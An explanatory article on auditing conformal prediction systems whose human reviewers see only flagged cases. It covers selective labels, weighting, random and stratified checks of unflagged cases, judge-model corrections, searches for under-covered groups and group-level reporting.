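When people review only the flagged cases, nobody learns the right answers for the rest, so an unflagged error goes unnoticed unless it causes visible harm later. The most direct remedy is for people to check a random sample of the unflagged cases. With enough checked cases, an auditor can also search for groups with low coverage that nobody thought to define beforehand.

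### What the reviewed cases can't show

Labels are called selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes become known. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the standard example of bail. If a defendant stays in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether they would have turned up in court. A closely related problem in medicine is verification bias, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to work from 1983.

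Conformal flags can produce an extreme version of this. In the earlier example with two possible answers and a threshold of 0.65, reviewers see only sets that contain both answers, so coverage among reviewed cases is 100% no matter how many errors the unreviewed cases contain.

Recalibrating on the reviewed cases makes things worse, because the software flags fewer cases each time. The right answers in those cases all have scores between 0.35 and 0.65. If the scores are spread evenly over that range and alpha is 0.1, the new threshold is 0.62. The software then flags only cases with scores between 0.38 and 0.62, so the next recalibration lowers the threshold to about 0.60. After ten rounds the threshold is below 0.52, and the software flags almost nothing.

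Adaptive conformal inference has the same problem if it learns only from reviewed cases. Each reviewed case counts as covered, so with the step size of 0.005 used earlier, 200 such cases raise the working miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2.

Labels can also be missing mainly for hard cases. *When does conformal calibration need censoring weights?* (2026) constructs an example in which 68% of an easy group but only 8.4% of a hard group have a usable label. The easy group makes up 89% of the labelled calibration cases, although these figures imply that the two groups are equally large. With a coverage target of 80%, the easy group alone determines the threshold, which is too low for the whole population.

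### Weighting the labels that exist

Inverse-probability weighting gives each labelled case a weight of one divided by its probability of having a label. In the example above, easy cases get a weight of about 1.5 and hard ones about 12, so each group again counts for half of the calibration set.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions for this kind of correction. Whether a label is missing may depend on the recorded features but not on anything else related to the answer, and every kind of case must have some chance of a label. Reviewing only flagged cases breaks the second condition, because unflagged cases have no chance of a label and weighting the labeled cases can't make them represent the unflagged ones.

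Weighting can remove large errors if the probabilities used to set the weights are correct. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated model that seemed to overestimate risk under one pattern of missing labels and underestimate it under another. Weighting recovered the true result in both cases. If the probabilities are unknown, they have to be modeled. *Conformal Inference For Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (2025) uses several such models to reweight the observed nonconformity scores, so that the result depends less on any one model.

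*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to online updates:

next working rate = working rate + (γ / p) × (alpha − error)

Here p is the probability that someone would learn the right answer for this case, and the software updates only when someone does. For a flagged case, p is 1. If people check 5% of unflagged cases, each miss they find lowers the working rate by 0.09 instead of 0.0045, because it represents twenty unflagged cases. A designer would need a smaller step size to keep the threshold steady.

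Many other conformal methods for partial feedback learn something from every prediction. In *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2024), the right answer becomes known whenever it is in the prediction set, for instance because a user picks it from the list. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends this setting to data that an adversary may choose. But if software acts on a one-answer set without review, nobody finds out whether that answer was right. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) updates the threshold using only selected cases, such as those with one-answer sets. This keeps the share of misses among the selected cases close to the target, but it requires the right answers for those cases, and people don't normally see the ones with one-answer sets.

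Skalse and colleagues' method obtains all its labels from random requests. They also developed a version that estimates its own coverage from those requests and adjusts its settings. In tests on altered images, this version's coverage was closer to the target than the original's.

### How many unflagged cases to check

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen unflagged cases and finds no errors, the error rate among unflagged cases is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Finding one error raises the upper limit to 1.6%, and finding three raises it to 2.6%.

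The sample has to be much larger for a group that makes up only a small share of unflagged cases. The table assumes that the auditor finds no errors:

| Upper limit on the error rate, 95% confidence | Checks needed | Average simple random sample needed for a group making up 5% of unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 2% | 149 | 2,980 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |

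A simple random sample of 6,000 contains 300 members of the group on average, but has roughly an even chance of containing fewer. A 95% chance of getting at least 300 requires about 6,600 checks. With stratified sampling, the auditor lists the group's unflagged cases separately and draws 300 of them, so 300 checks are enough.

These limits assume that the auditor chose the sample size in advance. An auditor who restarts the count after each error will eventually find 300 correct answers in a row, whatever the true error rate. The auditor also has to judge each case without seeing the software's answer, because reviewers often accept wrong suggestions.

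Even 300 checks may miss a rare and serious error. If 0.2% of unflagged patients have a melanoma that the software called a mole, a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of including none of them. A second model could rank the unflagged cases by suspicion, and the auditor could check the most suspicious ones more often. The result is still valid for the whole population if the auditor records each case's probability of being checked.

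### Unequal checks, unbiased estimates

Suppose there are 10,000 unflagged cases, of which 500 are patients with kidney disease. An auditor checks 300 kidney patients and 300 others, and finds 30 errors in the first sample and 3 in the second:

| | Unflagged cases | Checked | Errors found | Cases each error stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 500 | 300 | 30 | 1.67 | 50 |
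| Others | 9,500 | 300 | 3 | 31.7 | 95 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 33 | | 145 |

The raw share of errors is 33 out of 600, or 5.5%, but the weighted estimate is 145 out of 10,000, or 1.45%. The general rule is

estimated errors = sum of 1 / (probability of being checked), over the errors found

A wrong case that has probability π of being checked adds 1/π to the estimated number of errors if the auditor checks it, and nothing otherwise. On average it adds π × 1/π = 1, so the estimate is right on average for any mix of probabilities, as long as none is zero. Very small probabilities make the estimate noisy, because a single error that had a 0.1% chance of being checked adds 1,000 to the total.

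The same weights can correct the calibration set. Each reviewed flagged case gets a weight of 1, and a randomly checked unflagged case gets a weight of 20 if its chance of being checked was 5%. The weighted scores then represent all cases, which prevents thresholds from spiraling downward.

The best way to divide the checks depends on what the auditor wants to know. Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise overall estimate, samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. With the error rates in this example (10% and 1%), it would assign about 80 of the 600 checks to kidney patients, compared with 30 under proportional allocation. But 80 checks are too few to estimate the error rate among kidney patients precisely.

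*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) used separate samples to audit a language model's yes-or-no labels for LinkedIn records. A first round of 350 checks found 62 records that the model had wrongly left unlabelled and 8 that it had wrongly labelled. After weighting, there were about 22 wrongly unlabelled records for each wrongly labelled one, so the recommendation was to do more checks of the unlabelled records. For a version with an extra rule about locations, the weighted ratio was only 2.7, and the recommendation was to divide the checks between both kinds of record.

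Skalse and colleagues prove that using features and earlier results to choose which cases to check can't improve their guarantee against an adversary over checking at a fixed rate. On ordinary data, stratification can still save thousands of checks, as in the kidney patient example.

### Letting a model do some of the checking

A language model can judge far more unflagged cases than people can, but its verdicts need correcting for its own mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this formula:

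share of right answers = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here q is the share of all answers the judge accepts, s is the share of right answers it accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the judge accepts 95% of right answers, 60% of wrong ones and 93.25% overall, then 95% of the answers are right, so the estimated error rate is 5%, although the judge rejected 6.75% of the answers.

That estimate is fragile. If s were 94%, the error rate would be 2.2% instead of 5%. People have to estimate s and f from cases they have checked themselves, and those should be unflagged cases, because a judge that recognises errors in ambiguous, flagged cases may accept the same confident errors as the original model.

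### Kinds of error that nobody has seen yet

An audit can find a low error rate and still miss some types of error. The standard Good-Turing method estimates how often new types will appear by dividing the number of error types seen exactly once by the number of cases checked. If 300 checks find five such types, about 1.7% of future cases can be expected to contain a new type of error.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on that probability that remains valid however often the tester checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the limit is low enough. On recorded sessions of coding agents, this limit was tighter than a standard Good–Turing limit that is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. The method can also reweight tests drawn from a different mix of tasks. It was designed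 for testing before release, but the same calculation would suit a continuing audit of unflagged cases.

### Searching for groups nobody named

No useful method can guarantee coverage for every group, so auditors have to look for the groups that fall short. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi proposed one search, worst-slab coverage, in *Knowing what you know* (2020). A slab is the set of cases for which a weighted sum of the features lies between two limits:

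a ≤ v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_d x_d ≤ b

For example, a slab might contain patients whose weighted sum of age and blood pressure falls in a middle range. The search tries many random sets of weights v and, for each set, finds the limits a and b that give the lowest coverage among slabs containing at least a chosen share of cases.

The search used 1,000 random directions and slabs containing at least 20% of cases. On ImageNet, two methods with adaptive thresholds or scores had worst-slab coverage about 3 to 7 percentage points higher than ordinary conformal prediction. That comparison is more informative than any single worst-slab figure, because the search also picks up chance variation.

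Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, measured how misleading the figure can be. They simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected the noise, and calculated several diagnostics from 1,500 test cases. One method used a single threshold. The other used the true distribution, so every case had exactly 90% coverage:

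| Diagnostic | Single threshold | Exactly 90% coverage for every case |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the worst slab | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Coverage of the worst cluster of similar cases | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Average gap between clusters' coverage and the target | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Average gap found by a trained classifier | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

The true average gap for the single threshold was 9.8 points. Worst-slab coverage wrongly suggested a serious problem with the perfect method, while clustering missed most of the real one. Only the last diagnostic distinguished the two methods clearly. It works in four steps:

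1. Take test cases with known answers, and record whether each prediction set contains the right one.
2. Divide the cases into five parts. Train a classifier on four of them to predict from the features whether the set contains the right answer.
3. Use it to sort the cases in the fifth part into those with predicted coverage above the target and those below it. Repeat until every part has had its turn.
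4. Add up how far actual coverage is above the target in the first kind of case and below it in the second, weighting each by its share of cases.

If the coverage target is 90% and the classifier picks out 20% of cases as under-covered, with coverage of 70% there and 95% elsewhere, the estimated average gap from the target is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. Apart from sampling error, this estimate can't exceed the true average gap, so a weak classifier makes it too low but can't produce a gap for a method that has none.

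On eight real datasets, gradient-boosted trees recovered about twice as much of the gap as clustering did. None of these diagnostics can detect a group that differs only in something missing from the features, such as unrecorded kidney disease.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a model to estimate coverage for each case, but they report shortfalls and surpluses separately. An average shortfall of 3 points could mean that a tenth of cases are 30 points below the target, or that 60% of cases are 5 points below it, so they also report the share of under-covered cases and the average shortfall among them. They add up the estimated gaps directly, so noise in the estimates can make coverage look uneven when it is uniform.

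A shallow decision tree trained on the same data gives groups that people can describe, such as "over 70 with a high creatinine level". For an oversight scheme, the auditor would train the tree to predict errors, using unflagged cases that have been checked. The 33 errors in the earlier audit are enough for only a very simple tree.

### Confirming a suspicious group

Suppose an auditor examines 100 separate groups of 50 cases, and every group has a true coverage of 90%. Each group has a 2.5% chance of an observed coverage of 80% or less, so on average two or three groups will fall that low, and there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If the auditor reports only the worst group, a system with equal coverage in every group will usually seem to have a gap of 10 points or more.

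New data can show whether a group's low coverage is real or due to chance, because chance shortfalls tend to disappear in a new sample. If a suspicious group has 70% coverage in 100 new cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 79%, well below the target. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) uses this approach for worst-slab coverage, for example by finding the worst slab with a quarter of the test data and measuring its coverage on the rest.

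The alternative is to correct for every group the search could have chosen. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, repeatedly resample the audit data and record the largest difference between any group's new and original results, adjusted for group size. The 95th percentile of these differences gives a margin of error that holds for all groups at once. In a simulation with 4,000 cases, they examined 1,275 overlapping intervals of a feature ranging from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, no interval of length 1 had coverage below 80.2%, and none of length 2 had coverage below 83.0%.

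A less strict aim is to limit the expected share of false alarms among the groups reported as deficient. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values of m groups from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most k × r / m, where r is the permitted share of false alarms, and reports the first k groups. With 100 groups and r at 10%, a group with 80% coverage in 50 cases has a p-value of 0.0245. It would be reported only if at least 24 other groups were too.

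Cherian and Candès used their own version to examine 58 groups, defined by race, gender and age, in data on COMPAS, a risk score for repeat offending. It reported groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combine Benjamini–Hochberg with other tests. The second tests for gaps above a chosen tolerance, so that a very large group is not reported for a trivial shortfall.

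### What to report for each group

Coverage alone can make very different groups look the same. In this invented report, there are two possible answers, no empty sets and a separate threshold for each group with alpha at 0.1. The right answers are known for all 1,000 test cases in groups A and B and all 50 in group C. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Calibration cases | Coverage | Flag rate | Unflagged error rate |
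|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 90% (88–92%) | 10% (8–12%) | 11% (9–13%) |
| B | 2,000 | 90% (88–92%) | 80% (77–82%) | 50% (43–57%) |
| C | 12 | 90% (78–97%) | 60% (45–74%) | 25% (9–49%) |

The number of calibration cases helps show whether a threshold is reliable. Group C's threshold is the largest of 12 scores, and there is a 7% chance that such a threshold has true coverage below 80%. For groups with fewer than nine calibration cases, the report should also state whether the software used an infinite threshold or capped it at the largest score.

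Coverage can be compared with the promised level, but it doesn't distinguish A from B. The flag rate measures the reviewers' workload, but a low rate may mean either that the cases are easy or that the model is confidently wrong. Only the unflagged error rate directly describes the decisions nobody reviews. It needs to be read alongside the flag rate. Half of B's unflagged answers are wrong, but only 200 of its 1,000 cases are unflagged, so B misses 100 cases, the same number as A.

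Intervals matter most for the unflagged error rate in small groups. Group C's 25% comes from 5 errors in 20 unflagged cases, so the true rate could be lower than A's or almost as high as B's. If one patient contributes several cases, the interval has to be calculated by patient rather than by case. Zhong and colleagues resampled whole clusters of related visits for this reason in their Alzheimer's audit. With separate thresholds and a 95% target, coverage for patients with two copies of the APOE4 risk variant was 58%, with an interval from 51% to 78%. They had picked their groups in advance, so this wasn't simply the worst result from a search across groups.

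Reports should also give each figure separately for each correct answer, where there are enough cases. An unflagged error rate of 1% could come entirely from harmless moles that the software called melanomas, or entirely from melanomas that it missed.
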